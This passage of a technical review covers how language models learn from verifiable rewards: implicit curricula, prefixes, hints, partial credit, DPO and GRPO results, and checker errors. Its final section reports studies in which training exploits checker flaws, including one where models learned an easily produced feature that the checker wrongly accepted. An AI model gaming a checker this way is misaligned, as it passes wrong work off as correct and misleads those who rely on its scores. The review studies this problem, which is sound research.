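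This creates what Huang and colleagues call an implicit curriculum, in which the model moves from easy to hard tasks although nobody has ordered them. Training on short tasks keeps improving the steps after scores on those tasks have nearly levelled off, but more and more slowly. If the next task is only a few times longer, it starts to provide a training signal while the model is still learning from the shorter one. If it is much longer, the model's score on it stays flat while the last small improvements from the short task accumulate.

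The model can therefore be improving while its score stays flat. On a 100-step task, raising Δ from 0.3 to 0.95 leaves the pass rate below 1%, but raising it to 0.9999 brings the pass rate to 99%. Sudden improvement after a long plateau is often called grokking. Huang and colleagues prove that keeping the ratio R between neighbouring lengths constant, rather than letting it grow with problem size, shortens each plateau by a factor of at least roughly d^(C²/(C + R)). Here d is the number of possible states, and C measures how strongly the initial model prefers the correct result when it attends to the right operation. A smaller R shortens the plateaus more.

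The theory was tested on a small transformer. The model hardly improved when it trained only on 15-operation tasks or only on 45-operation tasks. When it trained on a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-operation tasks, improvement at each length carried over to the next. When the mixture contained only 5- and 35-operation tasks, performance on the longer tasks stayed near zero.

### When a final score can teach the steps

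Whether short tasks can teach the right steps at all depends on how the steps affect the final score. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, describe a solution as a series of choices between operations that the model already knows. For each step they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(pass, given the correct operation at this step) / P(pass, given any other operation at this step).

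On average, training makes the correct operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If ρ is at least 1 + α for the correct operation at every step and below 1 for every other operation, training time provably grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. Without that advantage, it can grow exponentially.

Parity problems are the standard bad case. The model must work out which of d bits belong to a hidden set and report whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Any wrong set, however close to the hidden one, gives the right answer half the time, so partial progress doesn't improve the score. If the initial model chooses at random, α is 1/2^(d−1). With 20 bits, a correct choice at one step raises the chance of passing by only about two in a million.

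In most reasoning problems, it is easier to recover from a wrong step. If each wrong step still leaves a probability λ of reaching the right answer, then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ, which is 0.25 when λ is 0.8. This bound does not shrink as the solution gets longer.

Barzilai and colleagues also show that a weak initial model can settle on a wrong method. In their example, inputs A and B are equally common, and the model makes two choices between X and Y. The output XX is correct for both inputs, YY is correct only for A, and XY and YX always fail. The model cannot tell the inputs apart and chooses X with probability p each time, so its average pass rate is

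p² + (1 − p)²/2.

This expression is lowest at p = 1/3. A model that starts above that point moves towards XX and learns to solve both inputs, while one that starts below it moves towards YY. If p begins at 0.3, the average pass rate rises from 33.5% to 50%, but the pass rate on B falls from 9% to zero. Training on the input with the easier shortcut turned the other into an all-fail input. When inputs share parameters, training on one can lower the pass rate on another as well as raise it.

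### Building long solutions from short blocks

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask what the initial model must be able to do before it can learn a long calculation. Their answer is about coverage, which here means the probability that the initial model produces a correct solution, not the share of inputs it solves.

If a 100-step calculation is split into 20 blocks of five steps, and the initial model gets any one block right 20% of the time, the model completes all 20 correctly about once in 10^14 attempts. Ordinary training on the whole calculation therefore has nothing to reinforce. Training on separate blocks is easier because one attempt in five succeeds. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that an algorithm can use the blocks to learn the full calculation. The number of checks it needs depends on the success rate for a block and grows roughly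 in proportion to the number of blocks.

Errors accumulate when the model joins the blocks. With 20 blocks, each must be wrong at most 1.25% of the time to guarantee 75% accuracy overall. The algorithm reaches this accuracy by boosting, an older machine learning technique. It trains several models in turn, trains each one mainly on the blocks that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote.

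The proof also requires a checker that can test the state at the end of each block, not just the final answer, and it requires each new state to depend only on the current state and the next input symbol. GRPO and iterated DPO with an answer matcher don't get feedback on these intermediate states, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

All three analyses assume the initial model already has the basic skills and needs only to combine them or use them more dependably. This is plausible for much of mathematics and programming. In Yang's comparison of physics solutions, every step that separated right answers from wrong ones already appeared somewhere in the initial model's attempts. The assumption is less plausible when a problem needs a fact or technique the model never learned.

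Correct steps also usually make a correct answer more likely, as Barzilai and colleagues require. This advantage shrinks when the model can easily guess the answer, because wrong working then passes the checker nearly as often as correct working. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are unlikely to require exponential training times like those for parity.

Huang and colleagues measure difficulty by length, which suits multiplication but fits competition mathematics less well, because a hard problem there may have a short solution that depends on an unusual idea. They acknowledge that hard problems may need rarer skills or forms of search that their analysis leaves out. The graph experiments point to the same gap, since adding easier graphs helped only when training on them built the skills needed for the hard ones.

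Rajaraman and colleagues make the assumptions that are hardest to meet. A language model can use everything it has written so far, so its next step may depend on much more than the latest state. They partly address this by letting a state represent a whole block of text. Checks on intermediate states are possible when a program has separately testable parts or a formal proof has separate lemmas, but most mathematics datasets provide only a final answer.

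### Iterated DPO on larger puzzles

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with preference training on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model must work out who is which from what each person says, and puzzles with more people are harder.

In most of their runs, the model judged its own solutions, with no outside checker. It judged each solution several times, and the share of favourable verdicts determined whether DPO treated the solution as a winner or a loser. Comparison runs instead checked each solution against the true answer, which makes them a direct test of checker-scored preference training. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Google. Training used puzzles with two or three people unless noted otherwise in the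 table.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| One round, own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% |
| Two rounds, own verdicts | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% |
| Three rounds, own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% |
| One round, true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% |
| Own verdicts, then true answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% |
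| Own verdicts, second round on 4–5 people | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| True answers, second round on 4–5 people | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% |

Preference training can transfer to harder inputs. One round with true answers doubled accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people, although no training puzzle had more than three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved, from 8.05% to 19.45% on puzzles with four to eight people.

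Transfer was limited in a weaker model. With true answers, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 20.9% to 32.6% on the smallest puzzles and from 4.9% to 10.0% on those with four or five people. On the largest puzzles, it started at 1.0% and ended at 0.7%.

Using harder puzzles in the second round barely changed accuracy on the largest puzzles. When training used the model's own verdicts, accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people was 20.6% after a second round on harder puzzles and 20.3% after a second round on the original kind. When training used true answers, Qi and colleagues found that overall accuracy was 53.3% with puzzles in order of difficulty and 48.8% with all the puzzles mixed together. But the ordered version also had an extra round, which may account for much of the difference.

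The initial 4B model judged a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, and got only 55 of the 100 right. Training on its own verdicts still improved it, but even three rounds of this did slightly worse than one round with true answers.

None of these figures shows that the model began to solve puzzles it could not solve before. It already solved about a tenth of the largest ones on a single attempt, and Qi and colleagues report that training on its own verdicts left pass@32 largely unchanged. Pass@32 is also a weak test here, because a puzzle with six people has only 64 possible answers, and random guessing finds the right one within 32 attempts about 40% of the time.

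### Competition mathematics with some help from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tests whether five models with seven or eight billion parameters can extend their coverage on ordinary mathematics. Each model went through three rounds. Each round began by drawing up to 256 samples per training problem, with three random seeds, to find problems the model rarely or never solved. The model then trained briefly on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model had written for problems near the limit of what it could solve. Finally, it trained with GRPO, usually on a mixture of problems it could sometimes solve and harder ones, though three of the 15 rounds used only problems it had not solved in 256 samples.

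Training with this curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum models beat the ordinary ones in 13 of 15 comparisons. The largest difference was on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its initial pass@256 was 73.6%, compared with 55.4% after ordinary training and 88.0% after training with the curriculum.

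Across the five models, 538 test problems had no correct answer in 256 samples from the initial model. After training, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before. Because the losses are so few compared with the gains, most of the improvement is probably real. The counts need some caution, though, because the published percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 initially unsolved problems, while the problem count is 86. For the Llama and DeepSeek models, the two sets of figures agree before training and differ by only five and seven problems, respectively, after it. By the problem count, these two models together gained 129 problems and lost 27.

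Some of those problems may have been unsolved only because the answers exceeded a token limit. The DeepSeek model started at 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, which is low enough for a reasoning model to suggest that the limit cut off many of its solutions. If so, part of its gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

The teacher's solutions also make it hard to say how much the easier problems contributed. Each model saw only 60 to 103 of these solutions over the three rounds, and the test problems were separate, so the improvement did carry over to new inputs. But the study compares the curriculum only with the initial models and ordinary reinforcement learning, so it does not separate the effects of the teacher, the choice of difficulty and the repeated rounds.

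Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not solve 113 of the training problems in 256 samples. After the third round, it could solve 77 of them. At most 60 problems received a teacher's solution while they were still unsolved, so at least 17 became solvable without one. Nine other problems went from solvable to unsolved, so chance may explain some of the 17. For Qwen2.5-7B, 21 training problems became solvable, but the teacher could have supplied solutions to all of them. Running the same three rounds without the teacher would show how many problems the model can learn to solve by training only on easier ones.

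## Can partial credit, hints or worked solutions make unsolved inputs learnable?

The curriculum experiment combined transfer from easier problems with a teacher's solutions. These need to be separated because a model that learns to solve an input from scores alone has found the solution itself, while a model trained on a teacher's text has been shown it. The table lists several methods for all-fail inputs that fall between these extremes, ordered by how much they bring in from outside the model.

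| Method | What enters from outside |
|---|---|
| Partial credit | A score for parts of the task |
| Listing the model's own wrong answers | The reference answer, used only for checking |
| Starting from part of the model's own rare solution | The reference answer, used only for checking |
| Showing solved examples of other problems | A method that may also work on this input |
| Starting from part of a reference solution | Part of this input's solution |
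| Training on a complete reference solution | All of this input's solution |

### Partial credit when every output fails

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem with ten tests. One passes six tests and the other seven pass five, so all eight fail. With pass/fail scores, these programs provide no training signal for DPO or GRPO. If the score is the number of tests passed, DPO can train on seven preference pairs, each preferring the best program to one of the others. GRPO gives the best program a positive advantage, which is as large as if it had passed every test and the others none, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

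Partial credit therefore provides a signal whenever failed outputs pass different numbers of tests, but following that signal may not lead to a complete solution.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems. Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. A program can remove the first colour on the tape and route the robot according to that colour, or add a colour to the end. In the HAS family of problems, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming language for the benchmark and explained it in the prompt, so the model could not have learned it earlier.

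The initial model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of the HAS problems in 128 samples per problem. Sun and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 742 problems and kept another 100 for testing. They compared three ways of scoring.

| Score used in training | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Below 0.01% when progress stops, after about 100 steps |
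| Share of tests passed, then pass/fail | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% |

Partial credit alone may have stalled because a program can pass many tests without recognising the pattern. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes all the tests where accepting is correct. Improving on it may require a different design that at first passes fewer tests. Yamashita and colleagues' small programming task showed a similar problem, where a model could pass nearly every check while almost never handling the one that mattered most.

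Switching to pass/fail scores removes the reward for such programs, but it only works if complete solutions sometimes appear. Each training step used 16 outputs for each of 48 problems, or 768 outputs. At a pass rate of 0.01%, a complete solution would appear about once in 13 steps, or 35 times in 450 steps. The long plateau therefore probably included some signal. Partial credit seems to have made complete solutions just common enough for pass/fail training to reinforce them.

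The training used no outside solutions, so this is good evidence that a model can discover a method it did not use before. It is less certain how far the initial model was from finding that method. If it failed on 128 samples for each of the 100 test problems, those 12,800 failures put its average pass rate below about 0.023%. The true rate was probably much lower, because at 0.023% the pass/fail run would have found a solution about every six steps. Several thousand samples per problem would give a firmer estimate.

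The recipe doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test. Continued training can also undo the gain. On REGEX, a family about matching more general patterns, the Qwen model's success rate collapsed some time after rising. However, a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same long plateau and sudden rise on HAS, so the result does not depend on one model.

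Sun and colleagues also got the model to master HAS without partial credit, by training it on basic problems, then on REGEX, then on HAS. When they replaced REGEX with an equally difficult family of problems about comparing numbers, the model did not master HAS. Like the graph experiments in the previous section, this suggests that an easier task helps only if it teaches the skill the harder one needs. Partial credit is more practical in that it doesn't require finding such a task.

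### How far the new skills transfer

The HAS result includes some transfer, because the 100 test problems used patterns that were not in the training set. Sun and colleagues tested transfer more broadly on a different group of problems, in which a program must predict the position of objects bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. They trained the model on 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. The model already solved some of these, so training used pass/fail scores throughout. The success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200.

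| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
| Easy, one level above training | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| New combinations of trained complications | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions with periodic motion | Near zero |

The combinations are the most impressive result, since the initial model solved almost none of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes combining skills easier, because a program can merge the part that handles gravity with the part that handles a moving container. A mathematics problem may instead need a new idea to connect two familiar techniques.

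The failure on periodic motion is harder to interpret. An accurate simulator should handle periodic motion like any other, so the learned programs may have been accurate only in ordinary scenes. The periodic tests also used a different prompt format and checked whole cycles of motion, which may have contributed to the failure. This model never received partial credit, so none of these results shows whether a skill learned that way transfers as well.

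### Why denser scores failed on graph search

Prakash and Buvanesh found that two methods for scoring intermediate steps did not help on their hardest graphs. This seems to contradict DELTA, but the two kinds of score have different sources. The graph methods work only if some attempts to complete a solution succeed, whereas a test suite scores the failed program itself, so programs can get different scores even if none of them works.

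A further experiment shows that the lack of a signal was not the only problem. Prakash and Buvanesh completed the unfinished solutions with the two models that had learned to solve most of the hard graphs, one trained only on easier graphs and the other on a mixture. About half of the steps now received a non-zero score when the first model completed the solutions, and 60% when the second did. The model in training still solved none of the hard graphs, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters.

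They suspect that the helpers were too different from the model in training. A step may be useful to a model that can already search a graph but leave a weaker model no closer to the answer. In DELTA, test counts depended only on what the model's own program did, but PREPEND shows that this is not always enough. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics (2025)* reports a related result from reinforcement learning outside language models, where more frequent rewards could lower the success rate.

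The experiments also differ in model size (1.5 billion parameters for graph search, 4 billion for DELTA) and in outputs per group (5 for graph search, 16 for DELTA). A cleaner comparison would first give the graph model direct partial credit, for instance for each correct point at the start of its path, and then switch to pass/fail scores.

### Starting partway through a solution

Most mathematics problems have only a final answer to check, so the checker can't give partial credit. A trainer can instead give the model a prefix, which is the beginning of a correct solution, and ask it to finish. The checker still scores only the final answer.

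A longer prefix makes the problem easier. In the ten-step example from the previous section, a model gets each step right 60% of the time, and only about 5% of its groups of eight are mixed. If the prefix supplies the first eight steps, the model has two left to complete, so its pass rate rises to 36% and about 97% of groups are mixed. Kim and colleagues did the opposite with nearly solved problems, using prefixes from wrong solutions to make the task harder.

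*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the prefixes from the model's own solutions. The researchers chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 samples, then kept sampling until it solved each one. They cut three prefixes from each solution, each containing 40% to 80% of its tokens. They then trained the model on both the prefixed and the original problems, using a reinforcement learning method that compares each score with the group average. They excluded the prefix tokens from the training loss.

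On the original problems without prefixes, the trained model's accuracy was over 45 points higher than the best alternative's. That alternative used the same solutions for supervised training before reinforcement learning. The comparison includes the computation spent on finding the solutions. On AIME 2025, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was 12 points higher than the alternative's.

Only the reference answers came from outside, so the model was building on solutions it had found itself. But the method needs at least one such solution to start from, and every problem in the training set had a pass rate above zero. The experiment therefore shows how to make very rare successes common, which can move a problem from unsolved in 512 samples to solved in a few, but not how to find the first solution.

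#### What remains without the prefix

In separate runs, Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with prefixes, and accuracy still rose on the same problems without prefixes. Accuracy improved first near the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones. When they used only very long prefixes, improvement spread much more slowly, but accuracy without a prefix had risen measurably after 800 steps.

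A prefix can help the model find a method that the prefix does not contain, so the model wasn't simply memorising the missing beginning. On one problem, about 90% of its continuations initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, because many of the prefixes mentioned it. Training made that approach less common and favoured another that had appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations. The same change occurred when the model solved the problem without a prefix. This evidence comes from a single problem, and the researchers identified each approach by searching for keywords.

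### Adjusting the prefix during training

A prefix that gives a 50% success rate at first gives too much help as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) therefore adjusts prefix length throughout training. Every ten steps, it lengthens all prefixes if the recent success rate is below 50% and shortens them if it is above. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes. In the last fifth of training, the method shrinks all prefixes to nothing.

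The training set had about 6,800 difficult problems from the DeepMath collection, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. All methods in the table used the same amount of training compute, and no model received a prefix during testing. The figures are single-attempt accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | MATH-500 | New DeepMath problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 57.8% | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 63.7% | 30.1% |
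| Supervised training on the solutions, then GRPO | 64.7% | 33.1% |
| GRPO with fixed prefixes | 65.4% | 36.2% |
| GRPO with prefixes on a fixed shrinking schedule | 67.4% | 36.8% |
| GRPO with adjusted prefixes | 70.1% | 48.2% |

The exact target matters little. Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% gave accuracies within two points of each other on the new DeepMath problems, while targets of 12.5% and 87.5% lowered accuracy by four to six points.

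Coverage also grew. With 16 attempts, the initial model solved 32.8% of the new problems, the model trained with GRPO 35.1%, and the model trained with adjusted prefixes 56.3%. Beliaev also tested the prefix-trained model on the problems that the initial model had failed 16 times in a row. It solved about 17% of them on a single attempt without a prefix.

Luck can explain only a small part of that figure. A model that solves a problem with probability p will fail 16 times and then succeed with probability p(1 − p)^16, which is at most 2.2% (at p = 1/17). If about two thirds of the problems were initially unsolved, as among the new problems, an unchanged model would solve at most about 3% of the unsolved group on its next attempt.

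The main version shows the model part of a reference solution written by a stronger model. When Beliaev instead cut prefixes from correct solutions found by sampling, accuracy on new problems was 46.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the reference solutions. Sampled prefixes exist only for problems that the sampling model can solve at least once. Reference solutions also cover problems it never solves, but the trained model then starts from steps that it may never have found.

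### Solved examples of other problems

A milder kind of help is to show the model solutions to other problems. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) started training with two solved examples before the question in half of the inputs. They steadily reduced this share to zero by the end of training.

The clearest test used Q, a compact programming language for financial databases that appears in little public code. The initial model's earlier training included Q, but the model solved none of the 136 test problems in five attempts each. None of the tests gave the model examples.

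| Training | Outputs that are valid Q | Tests passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Both trained models received partial credit for tests passed and a bonus for passing them all. As in DELTA, partial credit alone improved the programs, but few passed every test. GRPO mostly taught the model to write valid code, while the examples seem to have helped it use the language to solve problems. Showing examples to the untrained model raised its success rate only to 0.4%, so the examples helped mainly by producing better outputs to train on.

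The examples contained working Q code, which provided outside knowledge of the language but not the solution to the problem being attempted. Agashe and colleagues also tested five kinds of puzzle, using examples with reasoning written by GPT-5.2. With GRPO, the examples helped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all five. With RLOO, a related reinforcement learning method, they raised accuracy at sorting words from 20.3% to 67.3% but lowered it on two other puzzles, in one case from 8.7% to 1.7%.

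Too much help can also lower accuracy. On a pattern puzzle, accuracy after training was 26% with no examples, 31% when half the inputs had examples at the start of training, and 23% when all of them did. The model may have come to rely on the examples before training removed them.

### Learning from earlier wrong answers

The model's own failures can serve as a hint without any outside solution. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, did this for mathematics problems on which all eight outputs failed. They listed the wrong answers in a new prompt, told the model to avoid them, and sampled eight more outputs. If some of the original outputs had run past the token limit, the prompt also asked for shorter reasoning. They then replaced some of the original failures with any correct solutions, and trained the model to make those solutions more likely given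 the original prompt, without the hint.

Ruling out common wrong answers can make a rare right answer more likely. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, another 30%, various others 9%, and the right one 1%. If it could exclude the two common mistakes and keep the relative proportions of the rest, the right answer would rise to 10%. The chance of at least one success in eight outputs would rise from 8% to 57%. A model that never produces the right answer would gain nothing, and when only a few answers are possible, some of the new successes would be guesses.

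The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, tested without hints. "Several attempts" means 4 or 16, depending on the benchmark.

| Training | 4B model, one attempt | 4B, several attempts | 8B model, one attempt | 8B, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 22.6% | 48.3% | 30.4% | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 34.8% | 50.5% | 44.0% | 56.8% |
| GRPO with extra samples, no hint | 36.5% | 50.7% | 41.7% | 56.7% |
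| GRPO with extra samples and hints | 39.6% | 55.6% | 49.0% | 66.8% |

Extra samples alone hardly changed coverage, so the increase came from the hints. But with the 8B model, the request for shorter reasoning alone produced 5.7 points of the 10-point improvement over unhinted sampling with several attempts, so the model may partly have learned to finish within the limit.

The effect also appeared on training problems before the model received any hint. With ordinary GRPO, the number of all-fail problems stopped falling after about 150 steps, but with hints it continued to fall. Extra sampling takes time, but when Tang and colleagues stopped the hint-trained 8B model early to match GRPO's training time, it still led by 4.6 points with one attempt per problem.

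### Complete worked solutions

When the model fails every attempt at an input, a complete reference solution can serve as the preferred response in a training pair. Pang and colleagues used human-written solutions this way on GSM8K. If the model failed a problem all 30 times, they made ten pairs, each containing the same human solution and one of the model's failures.

A human-written solution is usually far less probable under the model than the model's own outputs. Suppose a human solution and a model-written one each have 100 tokens, with typical token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Their total probabilities are about 8 × 10^−31 and 2 × 10^−10. Much of this difference can come from wording, even when both solutions use the same reasoning.

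DPO doesn't account for this difference, because it compares each text's probability with its probability under the reference model. Suppose 20 of the human solution's tokens have a probability of 5%, and training raises each to 15%. The log-probability of the whole solution rises by 20 · log 3, or about 22. With β = 0.1, that gives a margin of 2.2 even if the loser's probability stays the same, and the pair's weight falls to about 0.1. The human solution is now 3.5 billion times more probable, but its probability is still only about 3 × 10^−21, so the model will practically never write it. The pair now has little further effect on training, although the pass rate may not have changed.

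On an all-fail input, a person wrote every winner and the model wrote every loser, so the model can also lower the loss by imitating human phrasing, without improving its reasoning. Lowering the losers' probability does not guarantee progress either, because the probability may move to other wrong solutions. The likelihood displacement described by Razin and colleagues is less of a danger here, since it mostly affects pairs of similar texts.

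The likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added keeps raising the human solution's probability after the contrast has weakened. They acknowledge that their method mostly uses outputs that are fairly probable under the model, and that the term's value is unclear for text from other sources. They did not test how much the inserted solutions contributed. Supervised training on human solutions barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions, which suggests that human solutions carry over poorly to the model's own way of writing.

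Worked solutions can still extend what a model solves, as the distilled model in Yue and colleagues' comparison suggests, though a stronger model supplied the method there. When solutions are limited, using them as prefixes seems to work better than training the model to reproduce them. In Beliaev's comparison on new DeepMath problems, adjusted prefixes scored 48.2% and supervised training followed by GRPO scored 33.1%, with the same reference solutions. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, supervised training made the model's outputs much less varied, and its pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

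A prefix avoids the problem of improbable text because the model only has to continue it, so training raises or lowers the probability only of tokens the model produced itself. The same approach would suit DPO. A trainer could sample several continuations of one prefix, pair a passing one with a failing one, and apply the loss only to the continuations. Both outputs would then be fairly probable under the model, and differences in writing style would no longer identify the winner. Beliaev, like Setlur and colleagues, used reinforcement learning, so the gains from prefixes in preference training have not yet been measured.

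## What happens when the checker accepts wrong outputs?

Most methods for unsolved inputs search for a rare output that passes the checker, then train on it. These rare passes are also the most likely to be wrong outputs that the checker accepted.

A checker's scores can mislead training in three ways. The checker may accept a wrong output (a false accept), such as a program that fails only on cases the tests omit. It may reject a correct output (a false reject), perhaps because it cannot parse the format. It may also work as written but test only part of the goal. For example, an answer matcher checks only the final answer, so if the goal includes sound reasoning, every correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false accept.

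Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that some kinds of checker tend to reject correct outputs, while others tend to accept wrong ones. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but the matchers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Test suites tend to accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger suite rejected, though only about half of these were wrong on inspection. Language models used as judges also usually err by accepting wrong answers. One judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and failed 16.2% of correct ones.

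### Why false accepts collect on hard inputs

Let a be the probability that an output is correct, and e the probability that the checker passes a wrong one. If every correct output passes, the observed pass rate is

a + (1 − a)e,

and the share of passes that are false is

(1 − a)e / [a + (1 − a)e].

The table uses e = 0.01.

| True success rate a | Observed pass rate | False share of passes | Chance of a pass in 30 samples |
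|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 1% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 8% | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 91% | 28% |
| 0 | 0.010 | 100% | 26% |

The checker's error rate is the same in every row, but the model produces few correct outputs on a hard input, so false accepts make up a larger share of the passes. When half the model's attempts are correct, 99% of passes are correct. A high average across inputs is therefore weak evidence that passes are correct on inputs the model almost never solves.

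Drawing more samples changes which inputs produce a winner, though the share of passes that are false stays the same on any one input. On an input that the model cannot solve, 30 samples include at least one pass 26% of the time and 300 samples do so 95% of the time, and all of those passes are false. More sampling thus adds more errors from the hardest inputs to the winning side of the training data. It also inflates coverage, as with the lucky answers that Wen, Liu and colleagues counted.

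False rejects have the opposite pattern. If the checker rejects 10% of correct outputs and the model is right 99% of the time, about 91% of the rejected outputs are correct. DPO would then use mostly correct outputs as the losers in its preference pairs.

Repeated rounds of training make the model produce more wrong outputs that the checker accepts. The ideal update from the DPO derivation raises the total probability of passing outputs but keeps their proportions relative to each other the same. For an input with a = 0.001, almost all outputs would eventually pass, but 91% of them would be wrong.

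### False accepts in iterated DPO

*Mining or Synthesis?* applies this calculation to inputs whose first passing output comes on the Nth attempt. If e is fixed and all values of a are equally likely beforehand, the expected false share rises with N.

Researchers sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and scored them with an answer matcher. They sorted the problems into three groups by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure, and mathematicians reviewed 100 passing solutions from each group. The mathematicians judged 28% to be false accepts in the group that took two attempts, 35% in the group that took three or four, and 49% in the group that took five to eight. Two language-model judges gave lower rates, which also rose with the number of attempts.

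These rates are far higher than wrong final answers alone would explain. The language-model judges had instructions to fail an answer if its reasoning was unsound, even when the answer was correct, and the mathematicians probably applied a similar standard. The rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance, so it supports the predicted direction but not the exact formula.

The proposed remedy, PACE, draws only two solutions. If one passes and the other fails, they form an ordinary preference pair. If both fail, PACE gives the model a wrong solution and the reference answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and checks whether the model can reach the reference answer again from the remaining reasoning. If it can, the corrected solution is paired with the original wrong one as the preferred solution.

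The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after four rounds.

| Model | Initial | DPO, 2 samples | DPO, 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 21.7% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 57.6% |

PACE took about a fifth to a quarter of the time of DPO with 16 samples. Ordinary DPO with two samples was just as fast and scored less than a point lower than PACE, so most of the time saved comes from sampling less. PACE's corrections add a small gain, about as large as the variation between runs.

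In another test, the researchers replaced 20% of the reference answers with zero, so the checker wrongly accepted any output with a final answer of zero on those problems.

| Method | Problems where an output matched the false answer | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 samples | 4.3% | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| DPO, 16 samples | 28.1% | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| PACE | 4.9% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

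Drawing 16 samples yielded many more false accepts, as predicted, but DPO with two samples ended with the lowest accuracy. The paper attributes this to a shortage of training pairs. A shortage does not fully explain the result, because the corrupted labels removed only 12% of two-sample DPO's pairs and 14% of PACE's. False accepts are one risk of heavy sampling, but they do not explain these results on their own.

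### Random errors and repeatable ones

Suppose the checker passes wrong outputs at rate e and rejects correct ones at rate f, regardless of what the output contains. The average score is then e for a wrong output and 1 − f for a correct one. GRPO subtracts the group average, so these random errors multiply the useful signal by 1 − e − f, which shrinks it without reversing it. On an input that the model never solves, every output has the same expected score, e, so random false accepts don't push the model in any consistent direction.

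A false accept that depends on a feature of the output is more dangerous than a random one, because the model can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this distinction matters more than the error rate. In one study they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the scores for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker also accepted any output with one easily produced feature, and accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

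Both results have exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed, and the coin-flip scores in Chaudhry's control run, where 1 − e − f is zero, did considerable damage. Some repeatable errors do little harm. Weak MBPP tests raised the training score by 8.4 points without changing held-out accuracy, and false accepts did not become more common over 800 steps. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

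Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how false accepts affect rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own APPS programs, varying how many were correct. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all were correct, 5.4 when three quarters were, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were. The gain was almost proportional to the number of correct programs, which suggests that the wrong ones mostly just took the place of correct ones.

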